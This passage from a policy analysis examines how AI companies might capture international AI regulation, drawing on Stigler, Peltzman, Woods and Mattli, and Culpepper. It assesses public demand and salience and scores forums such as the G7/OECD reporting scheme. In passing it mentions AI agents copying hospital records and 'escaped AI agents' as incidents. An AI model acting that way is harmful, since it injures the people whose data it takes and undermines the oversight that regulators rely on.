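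Verdier (2013), in *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*, finds that the financial industry supports some harmonisation because it makes cross-border business easier, but resists costly rules meant to keep banks safe. International initiatives usually succeeded when the industry, national regulators or the governments of the great powers strongly supported them and the others did not object. Efforts to raise safety standards generally failed. The 1988 Basel Accord, which set minimum capital for banks, was a major exception, but it grew much weaker over time.

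Companies can threaten to leave a country or stop selling there, and this threat is strongest against a government acting alone. Suppose a strict AI rule costs a developer $300 million a year to meet, and the developer earns $200 million a year in the country that adopts it. Leaving is cheaper than complying, and the government knows it. If ten such countries adopt the same rule and one set of tests satisfies them all, the developer earns $2 billion a year there and still pays only $300 million to comply, so its threat is no longer credible. Middle powers that fear losing access to advanced models therefore have a reason to negotiate together, while companies that dislike strict rules have a reason to prefer that they negotiate separately.

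Stigler also thought that licensing cannot work in only one part of an integrated market, because buyers go to the other part. If one American state had licensed junior executives and their salaries had risen, employers would have recruited elsewhere. Occupations with national markets, such as engineers and scientists, were unlicensed or only partly licensed. One country's licensing of AI models would be undermined in the same way if people could use foreign models.

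A company that wants a barrier to entry needs a rule that covers most of the market, while a company that wants lax treatment may need only one country with a lax rule and no agreement among the others. An assessor who looks for capture only in the texts that governments adopt would miss companies that helped prevent an agreement.

International negotiations also bring in more opponents. Most of the governments that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention have no frontier developer of their own, so the theory implies they should care more about harm and less about rents than the United States does. Organised industries can object as well. Ball lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the interests that AI threatens, and he expects them to press any central AI regulator for rules that slow AI down. He gives the example of requiring a licensed professional to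 review AI output that competes with the profession's work, and points to a bill in the Nevada Senate. Such a rule might be bad for the public, but it would be a case of another industry using the AI regulator, not of regulatory capture by AI companies.

The contest continues after the forum adopts a text, because states still have to ratify it or write it into national law, and everyone can lobby again. For example, companies might have an independent 50% chance of weakening a rule at each stage. If national governments may water down the international rule, companies need to win only once, and the chance of a weak rule is 75%. If the international rule is a minimum that governments must meet and may exceed, companies need to win both times, and the chance is 25%. In practice the two stages are not independent, because a company that is strong in one place is often strong in the other. The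 gap still gives an assessor a good reason to check whether a text allows states to be stricter, and whether anyone checks that they are not laxer.

In the model, these effects can cancel out. If a = 1 and b = 1, laxity is 0.5. If distance from voters halves b, laxity rises to 0.67. If companies can then put all their money into one campaign and this doubles a, laxity rises to 0.8. But new opponents in the negotiations might bring b back up to 1, lowering laxity to 0.67, and the loss of the exit threat might bring a back down to 1, lowering laxity to 0.5. The theory is compatible with Woods and Mattli's claim that capture is easier at the global level than anywhere else, but does not imply it, so the claim needs evidence about each forum.

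### Which AI companies want what

By Stigler's reasoning, frontier AI has few enough firms to lobby effectively. He conjectured that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign for legislation. It is less clear from Peltzman's reasoning whether officials will want to regulate these firms. He expected regulation to come first to competitive industries and monopolies, because an industry with a few firms already has a price between the competitive and monopoly levels, which leaves officials less to redistribute. He also expected it in fast-growing industries, where there is more to redistribute each year. Frontier AI has few firms and is growing fast, so these two predictions conflict. Peltzman also predicted that regulation tilts towards producers in a depression and towards consumers in a boom, so an AI slump might bring laxer rules.

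The companies do not all want the same thing. The main divisions follow from how each one makes money:

| Rule | Closed frontier developers | Open-weight developers | Chip makers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No binding rule | Gain: no costs or delays | Gain: no costs or delays | Gain: the largest market |
| Licence and tests for advanced models | Pay, but may lose some rivals | Lose if the tests assume control after release | Lose if fewer developers buy chips |
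| Duty to monitor users | Pay, but can comply | Often cannot comply | Mostly unaffected |
| Tracking or limits on advanced chips | Mixed: limits them and their rivals | Lose if they are already short of chips | Lose sales and pay for the tracking |

These are the theory's predictions, and a company's actual position may differ. Closed developers keep their models on their own computers and sell access. Open-weight developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run a copy. Ball notes that open-weight developers often can't monitor use, and that people with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often with little computing power. A monitoring duty that looks neutral would therefore be much harder for open-weight developers to meet. A free open-weight model is a substitute for closed developers' products, as margarine is for butter in Stigler's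 example.

Chips are a complement to AI models, so chip makers do best when many developers compete to train large models. They therefore have little reason to support licences that would leave them with fewer customers. Compute governance proposals regulate AI through the hardware, for example with export controls or components that report a chip's location, so the rules apply to the chip makers themselves. A closed developer might accept such limits if they restrict its competitors more, and the two most concentrated parts of the industry would then be lobbying against each other.

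Fixed compliance costs are a much higher barrier to entry for small developers than for large ones. A compulsory $50 million audit adds 5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but doubles the cost of a $50 million run. The doubt that one of Wei and colleagues' experts expressed about such barriers therefore seems justified at the frontier, but less so just behind it, where smaller companies build cheaper models. Ball points out that the frontier moves quickly, so a threshold that covers only the most advanced models today will later cover many more, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply.

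Companies that want barriers rarely have to argue for them alone. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers supported the same laws because they sold illegal liquor and had no legal competition that day. The two groups could help pass the laws without ever meeting, since the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason and the bootleggers had money.

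People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI and companies that would benefit from a licensing regime could form such a coalition. Yann LeCun has in effect accused Anthropic of being a bootlegger. Researchers who defend open models on principle could form a similar coalition on the other side with companies whose business depends on those models. The existence of either coalition doesn't mean the rule is bad, since closing the shops may well have reduced drinking. An assessor can learn more from the rule's details. If a licence exempts existing models, for instance, the exemption helps established companies and does nothing for safety, so only the bootleggers would want it.

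Ball doubts that this is a large danger in AI. He writes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. *Law Proofing the Future* argues nearly the opposite: concentrated benefits and diffuse costs tilt technology law towards incumbents, and companies like Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant for them. Neither has much direct evidence on AI. Ball's supporting note concerns Amazon, which grew by finding its way around existing antitrust law. This shows that one company did well without new barriers, but it shows little about the rest of the industry. *Law Proofing the Future* reasons mostly from theory.

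There are some counterexamples to Ball's claim. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) mentions that Facebook has asked for regulation and that Hewlett-Packard pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs. But a company can ask for regulation without asking for a barrier, and Hewlett-Packard is only one company. The lobbying over the EU's AI Act that Wei and colleagues' experts described fits Ball's claim better, because the companies wanted wider exemptions. His claim is also about past decades, when technology companies mostly operated without licences and so had few opportunities to seek tighter ones. Several AI companies now ask for regulation openly, but laxity is probably the more common aim for now.

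### What the theory does not explain

The theory is weakest at explaining new regulation. In an essay for the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman concedes that economists still lack a good account of why regulation begins and ends. American industries fought the consumer laws of the early twentieth century, the labour laws of the 1930s and the environmental and safety laws of the 1970s, although Stigler had said that industries as a rule acquire regulation. Peltzman thinks the theory is much better at explaining what happens afterwards, when an industry that failed to prevent regulation becomes prominent in the regulator's work.

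That is a serious limitation here, because international AI rules are nearly all new. It would be normal for developers to oppose a first treaty, so their opposition would not show that the treaty is free of capture. Their influence may well grow later, when officials interpret vague clauses and revise technical annexes and few people outside the industry are still paying attention.

Peltzman's own experience in government shows how suddenly an outcome can change. In 1970–71 he worked on a committee in the Nixon administration that wanted more competition between truckers and railways. Truckers and their unions lobbied hard against it. The railways and the companies that shipped goods stood to gain but did little. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, summoned the committee and explained that most congressional districts had a few truckers and a branch of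 their union, and the plan went no further. In 1975, as president, Ford told an adviser that he wanted a bill on the same subject within 18 months. Within five years, every item on the committee's 1971 agenda was law.

The truckers had not become fewer or poorer. Peltzman argues that the existing system had instead become too expensive. Inflation made lower prices in any large sector politically valuable, and the government was paying billions to cover the losses of a bankrupt railway. He thinks lobbies tend to prefer a system they have learned to work with, even when they would benefit from change. An AI rule that looks firmly captured could collapse in the same way after a damaging accident, and so could a good rule if it became expensive.

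Officials also want things that have little to do with industry support. Verdier finds that national financial regulators resist binding international rules because they want to keep their authority, and that great powers prefer informal arrangements because they can use their influence more easily in them. Either motive could produce a vague AI declaration without any company asking for it. A government that counts all its developers' rents but only its citizens' share of the harm would also choose a lax rule, even if the developers never lobbied.

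The hardest problem is that the theory can fit almost any result. In the simplified model, a laxity of 0.8 implies that officials weight rents four times as heavily as harm, and a laxity of 0.2 implies the reverse. Working out the weights from the rule and then using them to explain the rule is circular. Assessors need separate evidence for the weights, such as what each side spent, whom officials met, and what they conceded between drafts.

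## Checking whether those harmed are informed and organised

Officials give more weight to public harm (b in the laxity model) when the people harmed can make trouble for them. Woods and Mattli call this the demand side of regulation, meaning the groups that want or oppose a rule, and how informed, funded and united they are. The supply side is the institution that writes and enforces the rule.

Many legal scholars think that open procedures are enough to make global institutions serve the public. Woods and Mattli disagree. Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, a study of international banking rules, summarises the three conditions that they think must hold as well:

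1. The people whom the current rules harm have proper information about the social cost.
2. Public or private "entrepreneurs" give these people technical expertise, money and an organisation to act through.
3. The groups that want change share an idea of how to regulate, so that they can form one coalition.

According to a review of the book in *Journal of Global Analysis Vol. 3 No. 2*, formally open institutions stay inaccessible without broad demand for change. For example, if a committee publishes every draft but only AI developers employ people to read them, only developers will send corrections.

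### What people know about the cost

People don't spend money on changing a rule unless they know it harms them. Suppose developers persuade negotiators to drop a clause on testing, and an AI agent later copies a hospital's patient records, which the clause would have prevented. The patients will probably blame the hospital. To press for a better rule, they or somebody acting for them would have to learn of the theft, trace it to the agent, and know that the clause once existed. If nobody knows these things, officials can truthfully say that they received no complaints.

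The break-in at Hugging Face and the breach of Australia's health portal gave the public more information about AI incidents in 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew about the break-in at first. People learn of such incidents only if the developer or the victim notices and then decides to publish. The OECD compiles its public monitor of AI incidents from news reports, so the monitor cannot include incidents that nobody has disclosed. The planned US–China channel would carry alerts between the two governments, not to the public.

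Many Americans are worried about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

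People can worry about AI without being informed in the way the theory requires. Someone may fear losing a job to AI without knowing that the G7 has a code for AI developers, let alone what it leaves out. Even campaigners struggle to put a convincing figure on the harm from a lax AI rule, because that harm depends on the probability of accidents that have not happened. After the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, people could look up what the bank rescues had cost.

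These polls also covered only Americans, so they don't show what people in Kenya or Indonesia know, although the same international rules would determine how well those people are protected. A rough check is to ask a few affected groups, such as a patients' association or a drivers' union, which clause they would change. Groups that can describe the harm but can't name a clause are only partly informed.

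### Who organises them, and who pays

Two billion users who each lose $5 a year will not organise themselves, so somebody else has to organise them. Woods and Mattli's entrepreneurs do this. They need all three of their resources, because a group with money but no expertise can object to a draft but not rewrite it, and an expert with no money may be unable to keep attending meetings.

The British government's response to the banking crisis of 2008 is an example of what happens when those harmed are not informed and organised. Robert Jenkins, who then chaired an investment firm and its industry's trade association, recalls in the foreword to Pagliari's *Making Good Financial Regulation* (2012) that he watched bankers file into Downing Street to advise on a problem they had largely created, with almost no input from anyone else. Officials consulted more widely over the following months. A survey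 by Pagliari and Kevin Young in the same book found that fewer than 10% of respondents to consultations on financial rules were unions, consumer groups, NGOs or research institutions.

AI probably has more entrepreneurs than finance had in 2008. They differ a lot in what they can offer and in who pays them:

| Who | What they offer | Who mostly pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety non-profits, such as the Future of Life Institute | Technical expertise and campaigns | A few rich donors, many from the technology industry |
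| Research institutes on rights and accountability, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London | Evidence on how AI affects people, and legal knowledge | Charitable foundations |
| Trade unions | Members, lawyers and the power to strike | Their members |
| Dissenting employees | Inside knowledge | Nobody, as a rule |
| Election groups | Money for campaigns | AI companies and investors, among others |

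The safety groups get their money from rather few people. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has funded many other groups, mainly with money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, were both early investors in Anthropic.

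An assessor should record such links but not assume that they determine what a group asks for. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Such a ban would restrict Anthropic as much as its rivals. The greater weakness is probably dependence on large donors. If one loses interest, several organisations that look separate on a list of participants could shrink in the same year.

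Companies and investors also fund political groups directly. Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Public First Action may want what the public wants, but it relies partly on money from a company that the rules would bind, so it can't count as evidence that the people harmed have organised independently.

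Unions don't have this problem. They can also win binding limits on the use of AI, as Hollywood's writers did through their 2023 strike. But they mostly bargain with employers in one country, and they have to divide their attention between AI, pay and pensions.

Employees of AI companies know things that outsiders don't, and they take risks when they speak. In 2024 journalists revealed that departing OpenAI staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company, and OpenAI then dropped the terms. The Straits Times reports that an Anthropic researcher publicly quit in September 2026 over the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. A resignation attracts press coverage, but it doesn't provide a representative to attend two years of treaty drafting.

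Governments can also fund a policy entrepreneur to organise those harmed. During the financial crisis, the European Parliament sponsored the creation of Finance Watch, which brought together consumer groups, unions, housing associations and think tanks to counter bank lobbying. The international AI forums have no obvious equivalent.

The most effective opponents may be other businesses. Pagliari and Young found that large companies that use financial services took an active part in consultations and gained influence over the rules after the financial crisis. Banks and hospitals that buy AI could do the same, though they are likely to press only about harms that also cost them money.

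### Whether the advocates want the same rule

If the groups that want change disagree about how to regulate, officials can give each a small concession or cite the disagreement as a reason to wait. Companies can support whichever demand costs them least.

Advocates of stricter AI rules disagree. Safety advocates mostly want models tested for dangerous capabilities before release, and some want limits on training. Rights advocates are more concerned with how police, employers and welfare offices use AI, and want bans on some uses and a way for people to appeal. Unions want a say before an employer introduces AI. Development advocates want access to computing, models and data.

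Some of these demands conflict. Limits on advanced chips could slow a dangerous project, but they could also prevent a poorer country from training a model in its own languages. Open-weight models give such countries cheap access, but safety advocates worry that nobody can withdraw them after release. Development and safety advocates could therefore take opposite sides on a licence that restricts open models.

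The third condition is easier to meet than this suggests, because these groups need to agree only on how to regulate, not on why. Nearly all of them could support compulsory incident reporting, outside testing and legal protection for whistleblowers. A union may want incident reports because of accidents at work, and a safety institute may want them because of escaped AI agents, but the same reporting form could serve both.

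The best evidence of a shared idea so far is the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations, among them safety researchers and human-rights advocates, launched it around the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. They gave examples, from mass surveillance to systems that copy themselves without permission, but left the list to governments, so they agreed that some things should be banned but only loosely on which ones.

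Public opinion is similarly vague. The Associated Press-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) found that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the US government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Democrats were more likely to stress the environment, and Republicans economic growth and competition with China. According to the title of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Steve Bannon, an ally of Donald Trump, have both called for federal action, but this wide coalition has not yet chosen a rule.

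### How business wins when few people are watching

In the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience is how much attention the public pays to an issue. He developed this theory mainly from the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. Takeovers can lead to mass layoffs, but the public rarely pays attention to the rules that govern them, and so neither do political parties. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) argues that organised managers therefore get to make the rules, relying more on better lobbying and legislators' deference to their knowledge than on campaign donations.

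Expert committees are an important part of quiet politics. Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) points out that companies appoint many of the experts, or supply their own managers, which tilts the committees towards business. When an issue gets little public attention, nobody is likely to challenge this unless companies disagree among themselves.

Groups with less money can win by drawing media coverage to an issue, because governments respond to voters only when they think voters are watching. An account of the book *Quiet politics* (2011) gives the example of Enron, the American energy company whose collapse in 2001 exposed conflicts of interest in its auditors' work. Accounting rules had interested almost no one until then, but once they became a scandal, the usual tools of quiet influence mostly stopped working.

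Public attention can also split an industry. After 2008, once it became clear that Britain would impose harsh structural reforms on its large banks, each bank fought for its own exemptions. But attention does not always defeat business. When Swiss voters considered an inheritance tax, business associations stayed united and helped defeat it by persuading the press that the tax would put small and medium-sized firms out of business. Culpepper accepts that public attention can discipline governments on only a few issues at a time.

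The theory is about national politics, but it probably applies more strongly internationally, since Woods and Mattli find that the media hold global institutions less accountable than domestic ones. Few newspapers that cover a US state legislature every week also assign a reporter to a committee in Geneva.

### Whether AI still has low salience

By autumn 2026, the common claim that AI is too technical for the public to care about was out of date for AI in general, and so was the inference that companies can write the rules undisturbed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, reported by The Straits Times, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Some 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

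Fear of AI began rising before the summer's incidents. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports on a Chapman University survey that used data from the spring. AI harming the political process ranked third among all fears, just behind another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. No fear about AI had reached the top ten before.

It is hard to tell how much the incidents themselves changed public opinion. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about as large, sampling error alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. Even if the rise is real, the companies' calls for a slowdown and the resignation at Anthropic also came in September and may have contributed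 to it. The incidents probably kept AI in the news for longer without changing many minds, at least at first.

Voters can care about AI without ranking it as their most important issue. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), taken at the US midterm elections in November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial one, and large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Candidates such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio made data centres central to their campaigns.

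Campaigning against a data centre is much easier than campaigning against the Council of Europe's AI convention or the ISO/IEC committee on AI, because a data centre is a building in a particular place. None of these results measures attention to the convention or the committee. The convention's slow ratification suggests that voters were not pressing many governments to hurry, though governments delay treaties for many reasons. An assessor can get better evidence by counting news stories that name the treaty or standard, parliamentary questions about it, and comments on its drafts from groups outside the industry.

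AI politics seems to be noisy around headline agreements and quiet around technical details. A summit declaration attracts press coverage, and companies have to defend themselves in public. Only a few specialists follow the annex that defines an "advanced" model, so a company that lost the public argument can try again there. An assessor should therefore judge salience separately for each text, and preferably for each clause.

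Companies also generate some of the public attention to AI. The news that 69% of Americans had followed came from AI companies, so they partly chose what people were discussing. Culpepper notes that journalists value businesspeople for their expertise and quotable remarks. High salience is less of a threat to a company when it is also the public's main source on the subject.

### How long attention lasts

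Pagliari describes capture as rising and falling with the economic cycle, drawing partly on political economist Andrew Baker's study of the response to the financial crisis in Britain and the United States. In a boom, voters pay little attention to financial regulation and politicians avoid anything that might interfere with growth. After a crash, voters are angry and politicians gain by being tough on the industry. If the crash causes a long slump, fear of choking off credit can restore the industry's influence and lead officials to water down the rules they announced during the crisis. Moschella and Tsingou, in *The financial crisis and the politics of reform*, describe the international reforms after 2008 as "big expectations but small change".

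AI in late 2026 does not fit either half of this cycle, because a scandal has come in the middle of a boom, with investment in data centres supporting the US economy. Politicians therefore have reasons both to look tough and to do little, which may be why so much of the response has consisted of statements and voluntary commitments. A fall in AI investment might not help the public's side, since companies could then argue, as the banks did, that strict rules would delay recovery.

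Terrorism is an extreme example of how far public attention can fall. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) cites Gallup polls in which 46% of Americans named it as their top concern the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and fewer than 1% did in August 2026. But rules made when concern is at its peak can last. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, within seven weeks of the attacks, and much of that law stayed in force after concern had faded.

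International bodies are rarely that quick. If governments had started a new treaty in July 2026 in response to the agent incidents, it would still not be in force in November 2030 at the pace of the Council of Europe convention, with two years of talks and at least 28 months of waiting for ratifications. Unless something renews public anger, it is therefore more likely to shape the opening declaration than the final text.

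The public might stay attentive to AI for longer than it does to banking. Bank crises are usually years apart, but AI agents could cause several public incidents in a year, and people can fear losing their jobs without any incident. Groups that have drafts ready before the next incident will be much better placed to use it than groups that start writing afterwards.

### Misreading the evidence

The most common error is to rely on a count of the NGOs attending. Suppose the organisers of a summit report that 60 of its 200 participants came from civil society. Ten of the 60 might work for groups that AI companies fund, 45 might have come for one day and made a statement, and five might have proposed new wording for a clause. Only those five are evidence of organised demand, and they are weak evidence if their proposals conflict or they can't afford to return when officials revise the annex.

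Polls mislead in a different way, because respondents can give an opinion without having to act on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast. If one in a hundred of those people would change their vote over it, a politician has to worry about 0.64% of the electorate. If one in ten would, the figure is 6.4%, enough to decide many elections. The poll result is the same in both cases. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

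Assessors can also make the opposite mistake of treating the absence of NGOs as proof of capture. Campaigners with few staff may stay away from a committee because they have read the draft and think it is good enough, or because a sympathetic government is already making their case. Assessors can phone them to ask why they stayed away.

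## Checking how open the rule-making body is

People harmed by AI may be well informed, well funded and united and still fail to influence a rule, because the officials who write it meet in private and accept no comments. An assessor therefore has to look next at the institution that writes and enforces the rule, which is the supply side of Woods and Mattli's theory.

Woods and Mattli distinguish extensive institutions from limited ones. An extensive institution has open forums, due process (fair procedures that officials must follow), several points at which outsiders can intervene, and oversight. A limited institution is exclusive, closed and secretive, like a club.

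The Basel Committee was close to the limited type while it negotiated Basel II, the bank capital rules it completed in 2004. According to Lall, it met four times a year behind closed doors, and no record showed who attended, what they discussed or which outsiders they consulted. Its members came only from rich countries, although it intended the rules for the whole world. National legislators usually had to endorse the committee's agreements, but the rules were too technical for them to check properly.

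### What institution and demand produce together

Woods and Mattli combine the type of institution with the strength of demand and expect a different outcome in each case:

| | Only the industry is informed and organised | Those harmed are also informed and organised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited institution | Capture | Capture, with some concessions |
| Extensive institution | Capture in practice, despite open procedures | Rules in the common interest |

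Suppose governments are writing a rule on how quickly AI developers must report serious incidents. Safety researchers think 72 hours is right, and the developers want 30 days.

In a limited institution that nobody else is watching, officials and developers agree in private on a 30-day deadline for reporting incidents. If a scandal angers the public and campaigners organise, the officials still meet in private, but they need something to announce. They might shorten the deadline to seven days but exempt incidents inside a developer's own offices.

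Suppose the officials of an extensive institution publish a draft that requires reports within 72 hours and invite comments from anyone. Of the 40 comments they receive, 36 come from developers and their trade associations. The officials answer every comment in writing and extend the deadline to 21 days, explaining that most of the evidence favoured more time. They have followed every procedure, and the developers have got most of what they wanted. To keep the 72-hour deadline, hospitals, insurers and unions would have had to send evidence of how delays harm them.

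In this theory, open procedures therefore still lead to capture when there is no organised demand. Pagliari and Young found few public-interest groups in the financial consultations they surveyed. This gives the theory some support, but does not show whether more responses from such groups would have changed the rules.

Carpenter and Moss would not call the 21-day rule captured if the developers had sent no comments and officials had chosen it because nobody had explained the danger to them. An assessor who finds that the body was open and the victims stayed silent therefore still has to show what the companies did.

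In a 2010 review of Woods and Mattli's book, Yoann Bazin criticised them for saying too little about what an institution is. This is a problem for AI because the AI summits have a new host each time and no permanent organisation, so it is hard to say whether they are one institution or several. A body can also be open at one stage of its work and closed at another. In a chapter of the same book, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal divide regulation into agenda-setting, negotiation, implementation, monitoring and enforcement. An assessor will probably learn more by asking specific questions than by labelling a body open or closed.

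### Six questions with observable answers

Lawyers have already listed most of the things to look for. Esty (2006), a law professor, proposed applying the methods of domestic administrative law to international bodies. His list includes published drafts open to comment, a clearly identified decision-maker, documented decisions, disclosure of lobbying, audits and ways to have a decision reviewed.

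The checklist below reduces such lists to six questions. Each answer earns up to two points, and the boundaries between scores are a matter of judgement.

| Question | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may attend? | All affected states and outside groups | Some states, or outsiders by invitation | Only a few members |
| Who drafts? | Named people from many countries who declare their interests | Officials from a few countries or one organisation | Unknown people, or the companies |
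| Does the body publish drafts and comments? | Both | Only final texts, reports or summaries | Neither, and no final text |
| Who pays? | Many states, with no private money | A few governments, or a mix of public and private money | Companies, or unknown donors |
| Who can appeal? | Anyone the decision affects | Member states | Nobody |
| Who monitors? | An independent body that checks compliance | Somebody who gathers information without checking compliance | Nobody |

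The table below scores five AI bodies as they stood in November 2026:

| | G7/OECD reporting scheme | AI summits | Network of AI institutes | UN panel and Global Dialogue | US–China dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attend | 1: G7 governments decide, others support | 1: the host invites | 1: government institutes, without China | 2: all UN members, with outside groups in the Dialogue | 0: two governments |
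| Draft | 1: OECD staff, with advice from developers | 1: the host, then other governments | 1: members' own staff | 2: named experts who disclose conflicts of interest | 0: no joint text so far |
| Publish | 1: companies' reports and a summary of the first pilot | 1: final declarations | 1: joint statements and some test results | 1: the panel's reports | 0: each side gives its own account |
| Pay | 1: mostly governments, with a company co-hosting an event | 1: mainly the host | 1: each member's government | 1: UN resources and voluntary contributions | 1: the two governments |
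| Appeal | 0: none in the published rules | 0: states can only refuse to sign | 0: no procedure | 1: member states, through the General Assembly | 0: no procedure |
| Monitor | 1: OECD staff check that reports are complete | 0: no official body checks pledges | 1: members compare test results | 1: the panel reviews evidence, not compliance | 0: no public monitoring |
| Total out of 12 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 1 |

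A one-point difference between two bodies is not meaningful, because a slightly stricter scorer could reverse it. The gap between the UN bodies and the US–China dialogue is large enough that almost any scorer would find it.

### How the G7 scheme works in practice

The G7 scheme shows how much a score of 1 can leave out. Officials in the G7's working group on digital policy asked the OECD to develop a way to monitor the voluntary code of conduct, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting framework* (2024). On its website, the OECD says it was "informed by leading AI developers" while it worked on the scheme. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* also mentions input from academia and civil society, and a trial by 20 organisations in 10 countries.

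The developers therefore helped to design the form on which they report their own conduct. That may have been sensible, because a questionnaire that no company can answer is useless. But if the companies' advice counted for much more than everyone else's, the score for drafting could fairly be lower. The list of contributors alone is not enough to tell whether it did.

Version 2.0 appeared in May 2026. OECD (2026) reports that organisations from seven countries, including AI developers and companies that use AI, took part in the pilot, and that individual experts also gave input. The launch took place at an event organised by Tech7, a group of technology business associations. No single detail proves much, but an assessor should note that businesses were prominent both in the pilot and at the launch.

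The published rules are clearest about monitoring. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD publishes each submission in full. Its staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question, and has provided working links, but they do not assess or verify the substance of the answers. The organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge.

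An organisation can lose its listing on the OECD's website if its conduct turns out not to match its report. The OECD's staff do not verify reports, so someone else, perhaps a journalist or a former employee, would usually have to discover the mismatch. The rules provide no procedure for such a person to complain and do not explain how a company could contest its removal. Members of the public who see a company's logo on the website may easily mistake the listing for a certificate of compliance.

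The number of participants has little bearing on how open the scheme is. More than 50 organisations had promised to use the new version when it was launched, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. By March 2026, 66 countries and regions had joined a "Friends Group" and 38 organisations a partners' community, as CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* records. Joining is a way to support the process, and it gives members much less influence than a vote on the text would. The scheme does not get full marks for funding because the Indian technology company Infosys co-hosted an event about it in New Delhi in February 2026, as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* shows.

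### Reading the scores

The UN bodies do best mainly because of their membership. Under the General Assembly resolution that created the scientific panel, its members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. A small African state has the same right to speak in the Global Dialogue as the United States. Funding is a weaker point, because a body short of money finds it harder to turn down a company's gift, and Chatham House notes that spending cuts are already reducing the UN's technical capacity.

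The UN bodies have the highest score, eight points, but they cannot bind anyone, so companies have little reason to capture them. The two governments in the most closed forum can regulate nearly all frontier developers directly. The UN's high score therefore doesn't show that international AI rules are fairly safe from capture.

The total score can also be misleading for a single body, because published minutes and generous public funding do not make up for companies writing the text in private. An assessor should look first at the lowest scores and check whether they concern the stage where the real decisions are made. For the G7 scheme, that stage is probably monitoring, because the code already exists and the scheme was set up to show whether companies follow it.

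The scores have to be combined with demand. The Dialogue is open to every UN member, but a ministry with two people working on AI may send nobody, or someone who hasn't had time to read the papers. If large companies and rich countries' delegations then make most of the detailed proposals, Woods and Mattli's theory predicts capture in practice. The American public's interest in AI could have the opposite effect on the US–China dialogue. When a limited institution faces strong demand, the theory predicts concessions. Voters' worries may be one reason Trump spoke in favour of minimal safety measures.

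### Consultations that come too late

A rule-making body can publish its drafts and accept comments from everyone when it has already decided what to do. The best-documented example is Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital. The main question was whether large banks could use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans, which determines how much capital they must hold. The Basel Committee's first consultation paper, in 1999, gave this idea only a few paragraphs. The second, in 2001, included it as a detailed part of the plan.

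Smaller banks in the United States and Japan then objected that the rules favoured their largest competitors, and the central banks of India and China also complained. A later official study gave these complaints some support, finding that banks using the most advanced method could reduce their required capital by up to 26.7%, while banks using the standard method would need 1.7% more. Lall finds that the committee made only minor changes to this part of the rules between 2001 and the final accord. When five large developing countries protested at a private meeting in Cape Town in 2002, the committee's chairman accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

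On a checklist that asked only about drafts and comments, the committee would have done rather well. Two further questions catch the problem:

- At which draft could outsiders first comment?
- What changed afterwards, and whose comments asked for it?

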